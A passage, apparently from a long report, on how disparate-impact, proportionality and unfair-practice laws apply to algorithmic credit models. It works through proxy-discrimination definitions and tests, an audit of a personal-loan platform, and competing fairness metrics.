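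Many institutions ask whether a disparity has practical significance. According to *Algorithmic UDAP*, courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must prove it, and some commentators would set the threshold for approvals at an adverse impact ratio of 0.90. A lender can use that threshold to decide which models to examine further, but a ratio just above it is not a defence.

The federal employment statute lets a worker challenge an entire selection process, rather than isolate one practice, if the parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis. ECOA and the Fair Housing Act have no equivalent provision, so it makes sense for a lender to measure the effect of each important input as well as the total effect.

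Under the New Jersey Division on Civil Rights rules, someone can challenge a policy for its predictable effects before it starts, provided the business has approved, announced or otherwise finalised it. Nobody can challenge a policy that the business is still debating internally. So the lender can build and compare candidate models without each becoming a violation, but it should finish testing before it approves one. The rules also require both sides to offer empirical evidence, which anecdotes can supplement but not replace.

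Next, the lender has to justify the practice. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* concludes that creditworthiness is the only business objective that US courts have accepted as justifying disparities in lending outcomes. It cites *A.B. & S. Auto Service v. South Shore Bank* (1997), a case about a bank's use of criminal records in business lending, in which a federal court in Illinois required a "manifest relationship" between the practice and the applicant's creditworthiness. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a Massachusetts federal court rejected "market forces" as a reason for charging Black borrowers more.

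These cases are few, none involves an algorithm, and the ECOA rulings assume an effects test that the CFPB now rejects. Still, they suggest that an input predicting default is much easier to defend than one predicting whether a borrower will accept a high price without shopping around, even if both raise profits. New Jersey's wording may be a little more generous because it accepts a "substantial" interest, which the rules define as a core interest directly related to what the business does. Preventing fraud would presumably qualify.

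The last step is the less discriminatory alternative, where the law's exact wording matters. Suppose switching to an alternative model lowers the lender's accuracy by *a* percentage points and narrows the gap in approval rates by *d* points. The alternative counts if *d* is greater than zero and *a* is no more than some tolerance, *t*. If the law requires an "equally effective" alternative, *t* is zero. *Algorithmic UDAP* also found "approximately equally effective" and "serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect" in official guidance, and both seem to allow a small loss of accuracy. New Jersey removed the words "equally effective" from its test, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) pointed out, so *t* is probably above zero there too, though the rules do not give a number.

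Lenders have had to invent their own standards for how well an alternative model must perform. Some consider alternatives within one or two percentage points of the existing model's performance. Others accept any alternative within the statistical margin of error, or any that beats the model they used before. The last standard can be surprisingly demanding, because a lender that has just made its model much more accurate may have to give up some of that improvement.

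The outcome of a case can depend on who has to prove the third step, which is about whether a better alternative exists. Traditionally, the person suing has to prove the first and third steps, and the defendant has to prove the second. But under the Fair Housing Act, who has to prove the third step varies by court, according to Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026). In New Jersey, the complainant has to show that a better alternative exists in cases about employment, public accommodations and contracting, while the business has to show that none exists in cases about housing and housing finance.

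The sections of the New Jersey rules on burdens do not plainly put unsecured personal loans in either category, so a cautious lender will prepare to meet the harder burden. To show that no better model exists, a business can identify the options it considered and explain how and why it chose among them. The housing rule does not require it to examine every model anyone could build, which would be impossible. A dated log of the models the engineers tried, with each model's accuracy and approval gaps, could therefore serve as evidence, and a lender without one would have to rely on its engineers' memories.

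### Proportionality in Europe and the UK

Indirect discrimination similarly starts with a neutral rule that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to be eligible for promotion. The pass rate for ethnic-minority candidates was about 40 percent of the rate for white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that claimants do not have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group. This matters for machine-learning models because a refused applicant may be able to show a disparity without being able to trace it to an input.

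The defendant then has to prove that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. EU law similarly requires the means to be "appropriate and necessary". A court asks whether the rule serves the aim, whether a less harmful rule would achieve it, and whether the harm is excessive compared with the benefit. The second question resembles the search for a less discriminatory alternative, but the defendant bears the burden of proof throughout.

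The final question has no clear equivalent in the US test. The Court of Justice explained it in *CHEZ* (2015), which concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that put its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district and at an accessible height elsewhere. The company said it did this to prevent tampering. The Court accepted that aim but told the Bulgarian court that, even if no other measure would work as well, it had to consider whether this one was excessive, given that it stigmatised the district and stopped residents from reading their own meters.

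Suppose an input saves the lender €10,000 a year in defaults but leads it to refuse 300 more creditworthy applicants from an ethnic minority, and no other input produces the saving. Under the US test, the lender has a reasonable defence, because the input relates to creditworthiness and has no alternative. A European court could accept both points and still find the input disproportionate. UK courts also hold that saving money alone cannot justify indirect discrimination, so the lender should base its case on the need to assess whether people can repay, as regulators require, rather than on profit alone.

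For an effects condition in Europe, the lender's records must also include an estimate of how much an input or model improves prediction, along with how many people it excludes and how badly. The law sets no formula for weighing the two. Engineers can produce the figures, but someone with legal responsibility has to decide whether the trade-off is defensible.

### The laws as of December 2026

| Law | Sectors | Protected characteristics | Standard | Who can sue |
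|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA | All credit | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, public assistance income, use of consumer credit rights | Intent. Regulation B excludes effects, which two lawsuits contest | Applicants, federal agencies |
| Fair Housing Act | Home sales, rentals and loans | Race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status, national origin | Intent and effects | Injured people and organisations, the housing and justice departments |
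| New Jersey Law Against Discrimination | Employment, housing, lending, public accommodations, contracting | Race, nationality, age, sex, marital status, sexual orientation, disability, pregnancy, military service and others | Intent and effects | Injured people, the attorney general, the civil rights director, authorised organisations |
| Massachusetts civil rights and consumer law | Employment, housing, credit, services | For unsecured credit: sex, gender identity, marital status, age, sexual orientation, public assistance. A longer list, including race, for housing and mortgages | Intent. Effects in housing, and in other credit according to the attorney general | Injured people, the state commission, the attorney general |
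| California civil rights law | Employment, housing, home loans. A separate act covers businesses generally | Race, religion, sex, disability, marital status and others. Citizenship and primary language under the general act | Intent and effects in employment and housing. Intent only, with a disability exception, under the general act | Injured people, state civil rights authorities |
| New York Human Rights Law | Employment, housing, all credit | Race, national origin, sex, age, marital status, disability, sexual orientation, military status and others | Intent. Effects in housing by statute, and in credit according to the regulator | Injured people, the state's civil rights and financial regulators |
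| EU equality directives, through national law | Goods and services, including credit. Others cover employment | Race or ethnic origin, and sex. The credit directive adds nationality, residence and the Charter grounds | Direct and indirect discrimination | Injured people, with associations and equality bodies as national law allows |
| UK Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Employment, services including credit, housing, education | Age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation, pregnancy. Marriage in employment only | Direct and indirect discrimination | Injured people. The equality commission has its own powers |

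Lists of states that have kept effects liability can mislead a lender that does not make mortgages. For example, American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* (2026) names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules, but the three treat unsecured personal loans quite differently.

New Jersey has the clearest law because its statute covers loans whether or not a home secures them. The mortgage bankers' lawsuit is the main threat to the state's effects-based rules.

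Massachusetts's highest court allowed effects claims under fair housing law in 2016 (cited in Connecticut Attorney General, 2021). The state's civil rights provision on ordinary credit does not list race as a protected characteristic. The Massachusetts attorney general has relied partly on consumer law to address a racial disparity in unsecured lending, as in the Earnest settlement. A lender should treat the risk as real, but the law is less certain than in New Jersey.

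California law is even weaker. Its housing and employment law covers discriminatory effects, but unsecured loans generally fall under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which governs businesses of all kinds. The state's supreme court has held since 1991 that an Unruh claim requires intentional discrimination. Disability is the main exception, because the act incorporates federal disability law. A lender could apply its New Jersey tests in California anyway, for convenience or caution.

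New York comes somewhere between Massachusetts and New Jersey. In December 2025 the state wrote effects liability for housing into its Human Rights Law (Dolgetta, 2026, *New York codifies disparate impact*). It did not make the same change to section 296-a, which covers credit. But in April 2026 the state's Department of Financial Services sent a letter telling the firms it regulates that credit decisions with a disparate impact "may constitute an unlawful discriminatory practice" under that section. Orrick's *NYDFS reiterates companies' fair lending obligations under state banking laws* (2026) adds that the letter cited earlier consent orders and the department's power to impose penalties. A lender could argue that legislators meant to treat credit differently because they amended the housing section but not the credit section, though it would have to make that argument against its own regulator.

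The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, reported in its *September White Paper* (2026) that Illinois had also acted to preserve or strengthen effects liability, while a similar effort in Delaware had stalled.

The details of the Fair Housing Act entry could change. As of August, HUD (2026), the federal housing department, had not finalised the repeal of its effects regulation. The repeal would remove the official version of the three-step test, including the department's view that an alternative need not be "equally effective".

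### Using the law on unfair practices instead

Where no effects standard applies, some scholars and regulators have looked to consumer protection law. US federal law forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP), and every state has a similar statute. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test does not refer to protected characteristics or intent.

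The FTC first used its authority over unfair practices against discrimination in 2022, when it accused Passport Automotive Group, a chain of car dealers, of charging Black and Latino customers more. The CFPB announced the same year that it would treat discrimination as unfair, even where fair-lending laws might not apply. A federal court struck down the CFPB's examination guidance on this policy in 2023, and the CFPB dropped its appeal in 2025.

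In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Talia Gillis and three colleagues apply the unfairness test to models and argue that it is a separate standard that should not simply copy disparate impact. Their main point is that unfairness weighs costs against benefits, so it could accept an alternative that loses more accuracy than an effects claim usually allows, if the alternative narrows the disparity enough. In the notation above, an effects claim requires *a* to be no more than *t*, while unfairness requires *d* to be at least *k* times *a*, where *k* is the number of points of disparity that justify losing one point of accuracy.

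Suppose *t* is 2 and *k* is 4. An alternative that loses 3 points of accuracy and narrows the approval gap by 12 points fails the first test but passes the second. One that loses 1 point of accuracy and narrows the gap by 0.75 points passes the first but fails the second.

The researchers tried this on three public datasets, covering US incomes, German credit risks and mortgage applications in the Boston area. They trained many models on each, kept between 250 and 464 of the more accurate ones, and compared accuracy with the gap in favourable predictions, using values of *t* up to 2 and *k* from 1 to 4. On every dataset, each test accepted some models that the other rejected. In the German data, some models almost eliminated the gap between men and women but were 4.5 points less accurate. The effects test would not require a lender to accept that loss of accuracy.

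The simulation shows that the two tests can disagree, but not how often they would in practice. The researchers chose *t* and *k* themselves, as they acknowledge, and two of the datasets do not record whether anyone repaid a loan. Overall accuracy is also a crude measure of a lender's interests, because approving someone who defaults usually costs much more than refusing someone who would have repaid.

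Before a lender could rely on such a test, a court would have to settle several other matters, including how large an injury must be to count as substantial. If unfairness required a 15-point gap and disparate impact only a 10-point gap, a model with a 12-point gap would raise a disparate impact claim but not an unfairness claim. The court would also have to decide whether a refused applicant can avoid the injury by going to a competitor. Gillis and colleagues think not, because people cannot change their race and are unlikely to detect bias in an opaque model. That seems right if many lenders use similar models, but less obvious if they don't. The court would also have to decide which benefits count. If a lender could include everything that automation has made cheaper or faster, almost any disparity would look worthwhile, so Gillis and colleagues would count only benefits that could not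 be achieved without the particular practice.

The greatest obstacle at the federal level is political. Berry reported that the FTC had retreated from disparate-impact claims under antidiscrimination law, so the agency is unlikely to revive them as unfairness claims. A commissioner who dissented in *Passport* had already argued that the FTC Act is not an antidiscrimination statute.

States have more room to act against unfair practices. The Dodd-Frank Act lets state attorneys general enforce the federal ban on unfair practices by financial companies, and states also have their own consumer protection statutes. New York's used to cover only deceptive acts, but since February 2026 it has also covered unfair and abusive ones. However, *Algorithmic UDAP* cites a 2018 survey that found seven states exempted most lenders from their statutes and nine restricted private lawsuits against lenders and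 insurers. The hypothetical lender therefore has to check, for each state without an effects standard, whether the consumer statute applies to it and who can enforce that statute. Where the statute applies, the log of rejected models could be used as evidence against the lender, because a model that lost too much accuracy to count as an alternative in New Jersey might still support a claim of unfairness.

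## Choosing inputs and detecting proxies

Before comparing models, the hypothetical lender's engineers have to choose their inputs. They can meet the most obvious requirement of an intent-based standard by deleting the fields for race and sex. But the remaining fields still carry information about both, and a model that predicts default well will tend to use it.

### What a model can learn from an address

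Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. Half the applicants live in the north of the city and half in the south. Group B makes up 20 percent of the applicants in the north and 80 percent in the south. In both areas, 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B default.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from group A | 800 | 200 |
| Applicants from group B | 200 | 800 |
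| Defaults in group A | 160 | 40 |
| Defaults in group B | 80 | 320 |
| Default rate | 24% | 36% |

A model whose only input is the area will predict a default risk of 24 percent for everyone in the north and 36 percent for everyone in the south. Both figures are correct averages for their areas, but the area itself has no effect on whether someone defaults. If a member of B moved from the south to the north, their predicted risk would fall by 12 percentage points while their actual risk stayed the same.

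If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 30 percent, it refuses the entire south. It approves 800 members of A and 200 of B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.25. It also wrongly turns away 200 members of A whose true risk is 20 percent and wrongly lends to 200 members of B whose true risk is 40 percent.

The area is only a partial substitute for the deleted field. On average the model predicts a risk of 26.4 percent for A and 33.6 percent for B, a gap of 7.2 points where the true gap is 20. Adding similar inputs widens the predicted gap. Suppose the applicants' choice of mobile network also divides the groups 80 to 20, and is independent of area within each group. A model that uses both inputs predicts a gap of 10.6 points. With hundreds of inputs, a model could get close to the full 20 points even if each input contributed little.

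Most people would call the area a proxy for group membership here, but they might mean quite different things by "proxy". *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares the definitions in earlier research and concludes that none is clearly the right one. The choice of definition matters to a lender because each one needs a different test, and only some definitions match what a law forbids.

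### An input someone chose in order to discriminate

Regulation B's current definition is the narrowest, because it depends on the creditor's purpose. The model above is probably lawful under that rule if the engineers included the area because it improved predictions, but the same model is unlawful if a manager suggested the area as a way of keeping out group B.

An input that doesn't improve prediction can be evidence of a discriminatory purpose, because a standard learning algorithm would give it little weight, so someone must have forced it in. But a lender that wants to discriminate doesn't need such an input when a predictive one will have the same effect.

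Lenders and individuals who commented on the 2026 rule asked for more guidance on evidence. Industry groups wanted the CFPB to say that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment. The CFPB declined and left the courts to decide what evidence is enough. So a lender doesn't know how closely an input must track race, or how little else it must add to the prediction, before a judge infers that the lender intended to discriminate.

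Suppose a lender's analysts discover that the area predicts default only because it tracks group membership, and the lender keeps it anyway. The usual defence is that the lender kept the input because it predicts default, despite its effect on group B. But here, keeping it because it predicts default is almost the same as keeping it because it tracks group B, since it has no other predictive value. The legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose argument Tschantz describes, thought that an institution that carries on after such a discovery is in nearly the same moral position as one that chose the proxy knowingly, but they hesitated to condemn the practice before anyone had noticed it. Daniel Westreich and James Grimmelmann worried that making so much depend on knowledge would give employers a reason not to look closely at their models, and lenders would have the same reason.

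### An input that is useful only because it tracks a group

In a 2020 article, the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz defined proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that is useful to a firm at least partly because it has a disparate impact, whether or not anyone intends this. In one of their examples, an insurer finds that membership of a certain Facebook group predicts medical claims. Membership would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer also knew who had a genetic predisposition to cancer.

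An auditor can therefore test for a proxy by fitting the model once without the protected characteristic and once with it, then comparing how much weight the suspect input gets. In the example, moving from north to south adds 12 points of predicted risk in the first model and nothing in the second, where group membership explains all of the difference. This happens because of omitted variable bias, which means that when a model lacks a relevant variable, whatever correlates with that variable absorbs its effect.

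The test gives a clear answer here because the example is simple. Tschantz shows that it can mislead when two inputs carry the same information. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, gives either input a weight of 1 when used alone and gives each a weight of 0.5 when both are used. An auditor who starts with either input and adds the other will see the first input's weight halve and conclude that it is a proxy for the second. Lasso, a related method that can drop redundant inputs, may give either one a weight of zero, more or less arbitrarily.

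Group membership can also be a proxy, which makes other proxies harder to identify. Race does not cause missed payments, but it correlates with things that do, such as having no savings and no relatives who could lend money in an emergency. Suppose a lender's model includes a rough measure of family wealth. If analysts add race to the model, race will account for some of the differences in wealth that the measure misses, and the measure's weight will fall. The measure then looks like a proxy for race, even though both are proxies for wealth.

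Most inputs probably fall between the area in the example and a pure measure of creditworthiness. Prince and Schwarcz's definition covers inputs whose usefulness comes only "in part" from the group difference, so a lender that adopted it would have to decide how large a part is acceptable.

### A causal path from the group to the decision

In 2017, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues defined proxies in causal terms. The auditor draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The auditor then chooses which variables to label as proxies from those that the protected characteristic influences directly or indirectly. The model discriminates by proxy if intervening to change a proxy would change the distribution of the model's decisions.

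In the example, an arrow runs from group to area because of past segregation, and another runs from area to predicted risk because the model uses area. The imagined intervention moves people from north to south and changes nothing else except what the area affects. Their predicted risk rises from 24 to 36 percent, so the model discriminates by proxy. One attraction of this approach is that it only requires imagining a change of address, which is easy, and avoids the idea of changing a person's race, which is hard to make sense of.

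The definition allows effects to cancel. Suppose living in the south raises an applicant's predicted risk by 12 points through the address field but also means cheaper rent, which lowers it by 12. Moving someone south would leave the prediction unchanged, so the model would pass. That seems reasonable if the concern is whether southerners are at a disadvantage, but it is less reassuring to someone who thinks the model should not use the address.

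The definition also misses inputs that correlate with a characteristic without being caused by it. Tschantz gives the example of an employer that wants to avoid people with high medical costs and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health makes people both willing to gather carts and cheap to insure. Neither causes the other, so the question would not count as a proxy for medical costs, even though the answers predict those costs very well.

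The main obstacle for a lender is drawing the diagram, because two economists could agree about every correlation in the data and still draw different arrows. Most would probably draw one from race to income, through discrimination in schooling and employment, which would make income a possible proxy too. The diagram can't be used to settle whether to label income a proxy, because that is a moral and legal judgement.

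### A part of the trained model

An auditor can look inside the model, rather than at its inputs, for a calculation that amounts to guessing someone's group. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that breaks a model into its intermediate steps and flags any step that is both strongly associated with a protected characteristic and influential on the final decision.

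They measure association with a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the step and the characteristic are unrelated and 1 means that each determines the other. For a step X and a characteristic Z, the score is

1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains about X once Z is known, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about both together. In the area example, each of the two conditional entropies is about 0.72 and the joint entropy is about 1.72, so the score is about 0.16. Influence is the probability that the decision would change if the step's result came from another applicant chosen at random. If the lender approves the north and refuses the south, this probability is 0.5. The auditor sets a threshold for each number.

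The score counts prediction in both directions because a one-way rule would flag most machine-learning models. With enough inputs, almost any characteristic can be predicted from all of them together. A full postcode may reveal someone's likely race, but race doesn't reveal the postcode, so the method doesn't flag the postcode itself. It does flag a step that sorts postcodes into mostly white and mostly Black ones.

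Datta and colleagues illustrate this with a city that has two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. A bank that lends in one white and one Black postcode uses postcodes without using race. Another bank sorts the postcodes by race, then hides this by also making offers to people in the Black postcodes who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. Its offers show no association with race, so comparing approval rates would not reveal the sorting. The method detects the sorting step, which is still in the model.

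The researchers tested the method on a public dataset of about 48,000 people, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as approval for a loan. They removed gender and trained a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree's first question was about relationship status, which included the values "husband" and "wife". Their repair procedure tries to bring a flagged step below the thresholds with the least loss of accuracy. Here it kept the relationship question and replaced a later question about education with a constant, after which relationship status had much less influence. In a smaller set of 125 Japanese credit applications, the tree's first question was whether the applicant was unemployed. This question was more strongly associated with gender than the whole model was, but the researchers noted that a lender might well justify it as a business necessity.

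The method relies on a person to decide which flagged steps are acceptable. It also needs the model's code and data on the protected characteristic, so most outsiders cannot use it. It can miss many weak proxies that have a strong effect only in combination, which is a serious gap for a credit model with hundreds of inputs. And because it examines the model's code as well as its behavior, a programmer could evade it by writing the same calculation differently. This weakness is hard to avoid, because the researchers proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties that one would naturally want it to have.

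### Input lists and correlation screens

Lenders mostly use simpler methods. According to the people Black and colleagues interviewed, lenders draw up the red, yellow and green lists of variables through two kinds of review. In the qualitative review, staff judge whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. In the quantitative review, they measure how strongly each input correlates with a protected characteristic.

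Both reviews are worth doing, because the first would catch an input that nobody could defend to an examiner, and both leave a record of the lender's reasons. But a correlation does not show why an input is useful. We can see this by keeping the same two groups and default rates but letting income now explain the whole difference between the groups. In either group, high-income applicants default at a rate of 10 percent and low-income applicants at 50 percent. Group A has 750 high-income applicants out of 1,000 and group B has 250 out of 1,000, which again produces default rates of 20 and 40 percent.

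| | Area example | Income example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with group | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Association score | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Effect on predicted default, group left out | 12 points | 40 points |
| Effect on predicted default, group included | 0 points | 40 points |
| Repaying applicants in A who live in the north or have a high income | 80% | 84% |
| Repaying applicants in B who live in the north or have a high income | 20% | 38% |

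The area and income have similar correlations with group membership. A screen that rejects any input with a correlation above 0.4 removes both, so the lender loses income, which measures the ability to repay. A screen set at 0.7 keeps both. Only comparing models with and without group membership clearly distinguishes the two inputs.

Correlations also change with the population. Tschantz imagines an input that has no correlation with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. It isn't obvious which of these correlations a lender should use if it wants one model for many places. A review that takes inputs one at a time can also miss proxies formed by combinations of inputs. For example, it can approve both home language and country of residence, even though home language is a better predictor of whether someone is an immigrant when their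 country of residence is also known.

The lists may also cover too few characteristics. One engineer told Black and colleagues that firms tested credit models mainly for disparate impact by race and sex, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. A lender that used the same tests in Europe could easily overlook an input that correlates with nationality.

### Testing each input against its purpose

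Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, and three co-authors proposed a more demanding screen called the input accountability test. It starts from the quality the decision-maker is legitimately looking for. Suppose a prison wants strong guards and uses height as a measure of strength. An analyst works out how much of the variation in height is explained by strength, then checks whether the unexplained part correlates with sex. It almost certainly does, because a woman is likely to be shorter than an equally strong man. Height therefore fails the test, because it penalises women who are strong enough for the job.

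For a lender, the natural target is repayment. Area rightly fails the test. Among applicants who would repay, 80 percent of those in A live in the north and only 20 percent of those in B do, so judging by area penalises creditworthy members of B. The test improves on a plain correlation screen because it is tied to the business purpose, much as an effects-based standard is.

But income fails too. Among applicants who would repay, 84 percent of those in A have high incomes, compared with 38 percent of those in B. This happens even though income predicts default equally well in both groups and explains the entire difference between them. The reason is that repayment is partly a matter of luck. Half of the people with low incomes repay, and more of them belong to B. If the lender could observe each person's underlying risk, income would pass, because in this example it determines that risk completely.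 In practice the lender sees only whether a past borrower repaid. (The theorems on calibration and error rates describe the same difficulty for whole models.)

A lender that applied the test strictly to repayment outcomes might have to give up many of its best inputs. The test seems more useful for choosing between inputs that predict about equally well, or for finding inputs that penalize creditworthy applicants heavily compared with what they add to prediction. With very large samples, almost any input will fail a test for zero correlation, so the lender would need to set a tolerance here as well.

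### Removing the borrowed part of an input's weight

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011 that a lender keep its inputs but correct their weights. Analysts first fit the model with group membership included, so that the weights on other inputs don't reflect the group's effect. When making decisions, the model then uses the average group effect for every applicant, regardless of the applicant's own group.

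In the area example, the fitted model starts at 20 percent and adds 20 points for membership in B and nothing for the area. Half the applicants belong to B, so the average group effect is 10 points, and everyone gets a prediction of 30 percent.

Dropping the area would have given the same result, so the example gives no reason to use Pope and Sydnor's method. Suppose instead that living in the south adds 5 points of risk for everyone, perhaps because a large employer there has closed. The true risks in the north and south are then 20 and 25 percent for group A, and 40 and 45 percent for group B. A blind model that uses the area predicts 24 percent in the north and 41 percent in the south. Of that 17-point difference, 12 points come from group membership. A model without the area predicts 32.5 percent for everyone and so misses the effect of the closure. Their method predicts 30 percent in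 the north and 35 percent in the south, which keeps the area's own 5 points and removes the other 12.

This is the most precise of the remedies, but removing proxies generally makes a model less accurate about groups, because the proxies were supplying some of the missing information. In the original example, the resulting model predicts 30 percent for both groups, whose true rates are 20 and 40 percent. The blind model's averages, 26.4 and 33.6 percent, were closer to the true rates.

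The method also does not reduce a gap that comes from legitimate inputs. In the income example, group membership has no effect once income is in the model, so the method has nothing to average out and the predictions stay at 10 and 50 percent. Group B still faces far more refusals, and the lender would still have to defend that gap under an effects-based standard.

This method is simplest in a linear model, where the group effect is a single number. In a more complex model, the lender can calculate each applicant's risk twice, once as a member of each group, and average the results, weighted by the groups' shares. The average depends on the model's estimate of the group effect, which can be unreliable when many inputs overlap. The lender also needs group data to fit the model, and whether the law allows this use is a separate dispute.

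### Why controlling inputs doesn't control outcomes

Talia Gillis objected to this approach in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). Using real mortgage data, she simulated a lender that sets prices by algorithm and tested the main ways of restricting inputs: removing protected characteristics and their proxies, limiting the model to an approved list, and neutralising the group effect statistically. She concluded that these restrictions fail to achieve their own aims, because correlations in large datasets are so common, and machine learning so flexible, that excluding race cannot guarantee it has no influence. She also found that including a protected characteristic can sometimes reduce disparities. She argued that regulators should test a model's effects on different groups.

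The two examples support her main point. You can't tell how large the gap in approvals will be just from knowing that a model uses the area, or that it uses income, because the gap also depends on the cut-off, the other inputs and who applies. An input that correlates with a group may even help its members. If more people in B than in A rent their homes, a record of regular rent payments will correlate with membership of B, and a correlation screen might remove it. Yet that record could be the best evidence a lender has about applicants in B who have never had a credit card.

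Her objection is weaker under an intent-based standard. Even if outcomes happened to be equal, a lender would be liable for deliberately using a proxy or, in Europe, for using an input that exactly matches a protected characteristic. The lender therefore still has to review its inputs, but it can measure effects directly instead of treating a clean review as evidence about them.

### The fintech audit

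*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, which Bartlett later wrote with Madison Coots, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, audits a blind model used by an online US platform that makes unsecured personal loans. The platform approves and prices loans without human involvement. The main dataset contains 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with every monthly repayment and all the inputs to the platform's risk model.

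The researchers compared how much the platform earned from each group. By reasoning that goes back to Gary Becker, a lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same return from everyone, so a higher return on one group's loans suggests that the lender charged that group too much for its risk. The researchers pooled each group's repayments and calculated the annual internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which the discounted repayments equal the amount lent. This method avoids the weakness in comparing default rates that was raised in the debate over the Boston study.

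| Borrowers | Annual return | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | 13.4% | 20.2% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | 10.6% to 12.4% | 19.1% to 20.3% |
| Men | 8.3% | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| Women | 9.1% | 10.5% | 19.6% |

Black borrowers paid slightly higher interest than white borrowers on average, but not by enough to cover their higher rate of default. Women paid almost the same as men and defaulted less. The platform's prices therefore favoured Black borrowers and men relative to their risk.

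The researchers considered other explanations for the lower returns on loans to Black borrowers and men. A cautious lender might accept lower returns on safer loans, but these groups were among the riskier ones, and the platform had set higher target returns for them. These borrowers might also have been better at shopping around and accepted only the cheapest offers. But the gaps remained when the researchers used 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 to estimate what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first asked for.

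That left the risk model. The platform would not share its scores, so the researchers built a blind model from the same inputs. It was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated default risk among Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it among women. The platform's own prices showed the same pattern, since at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

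We would expect this kind of error from the area example, since imperfect proxies pull each group's estimate towards the overall average. But it doesn't always happen. Hispanic borrowers also had an above-average default rate, 12.4 percent, and the blind model estimated their risk accurately, apparently because its inputs captured whatever raised it. The researchers could not say what the inputs missed about Black borrowers. They mention help from friends and family in a crisis, which credit files don't record, as one possibility.

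An aware model, with race and gender as inputs, was calibrated for every group but hardly any better than the blind model at ranking people. The probability of scoring a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer was 66.7 percent for the aware model and 66.5 percent for the blind one. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen no reason to worry about the blind model.

However, the two models would have treated people differently. Coots and colleagues estimated that switching to the aware model would lower approval rates by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men, and raise them by about 1 point for the other racial groups and 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and stay about the same for everyone else. So on this platform, excluding protected characteristics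 helped Black applicants and hurt women, and a lender could not describe it as good or bad for protected groups in general.

These figures come from one lender, and the size and direction of the errors may differ elsewhere. Other research has found that credit scores underestimate default risk for Black borrowers and, in subprime lending, overestimate it for women, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to this lender. The researchers also had to estimate race and gender, mainly from names, which may have made the racial gaps appear smaller than they were.

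The larger limitation is that returns exist only for loans the platform made, so the audit can assess prices but not refusals. A lender that turned away Black applicants at random and accurately priced the loans it made would pass it.

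## Choosing a measure of unequal effects

The hypothetical lender has to compare its decisions about everyone who applied so that it can judge its refusals as well as its prices. A claim of unequal effects starts from a disparity, but most laws don't specify how to measure one, and the usual measures give different results for the same model.

### The candidates

The earlier example with two groups of 1,000 applicants illustrates all of them. In group A, 800 people would repay and the model approves 800. In group B, 600 would repay and the model approves 600.

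| Measure | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Share of all applicants approved | 80% | 60% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of repayers approved | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of defaulters approved | 40% | 15% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of approved applicants who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Calibration | Default rate in each risk grade | 10%, 50%, 90% | 10%, 50%, 90% |

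Statistical parity, or demographic parity, means that groups have equal approval rates. Error rate balance, or equalised odds, means that they have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Predictive parity means that they have equal predictive values.

Calibration concerns every grade of the score, while predictive parity concerns only the people above the cut-off, taken together. If the lender also approved the 50 percent grade, the score's calibration would not change, but 84 percent of the approved applicants in A would repay, compared with 87 percent in B.

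These distinctions became a public controversy in 2016 because of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both races. Both claims were correct, and in the Florida data at issue, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that when reoffending rates differ in this way, a score with equal predictive values for both groups must have different error rates.

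### Why the false positive rates must differ

Her proof is a short piece of bookkeeping. Take a group of N applicants with base rate p, so that pN of them would repay. The lender approves a share TPR of these, which gives TPR × pN loans that end in repayment. Those loans are a share PPV of all the loans it makes, so it makes TPR × pN / PPV loans altogether, and a share 1 − PPV of them default. Dividing the defaults by the (1 − p)N applicants who would default gives

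FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

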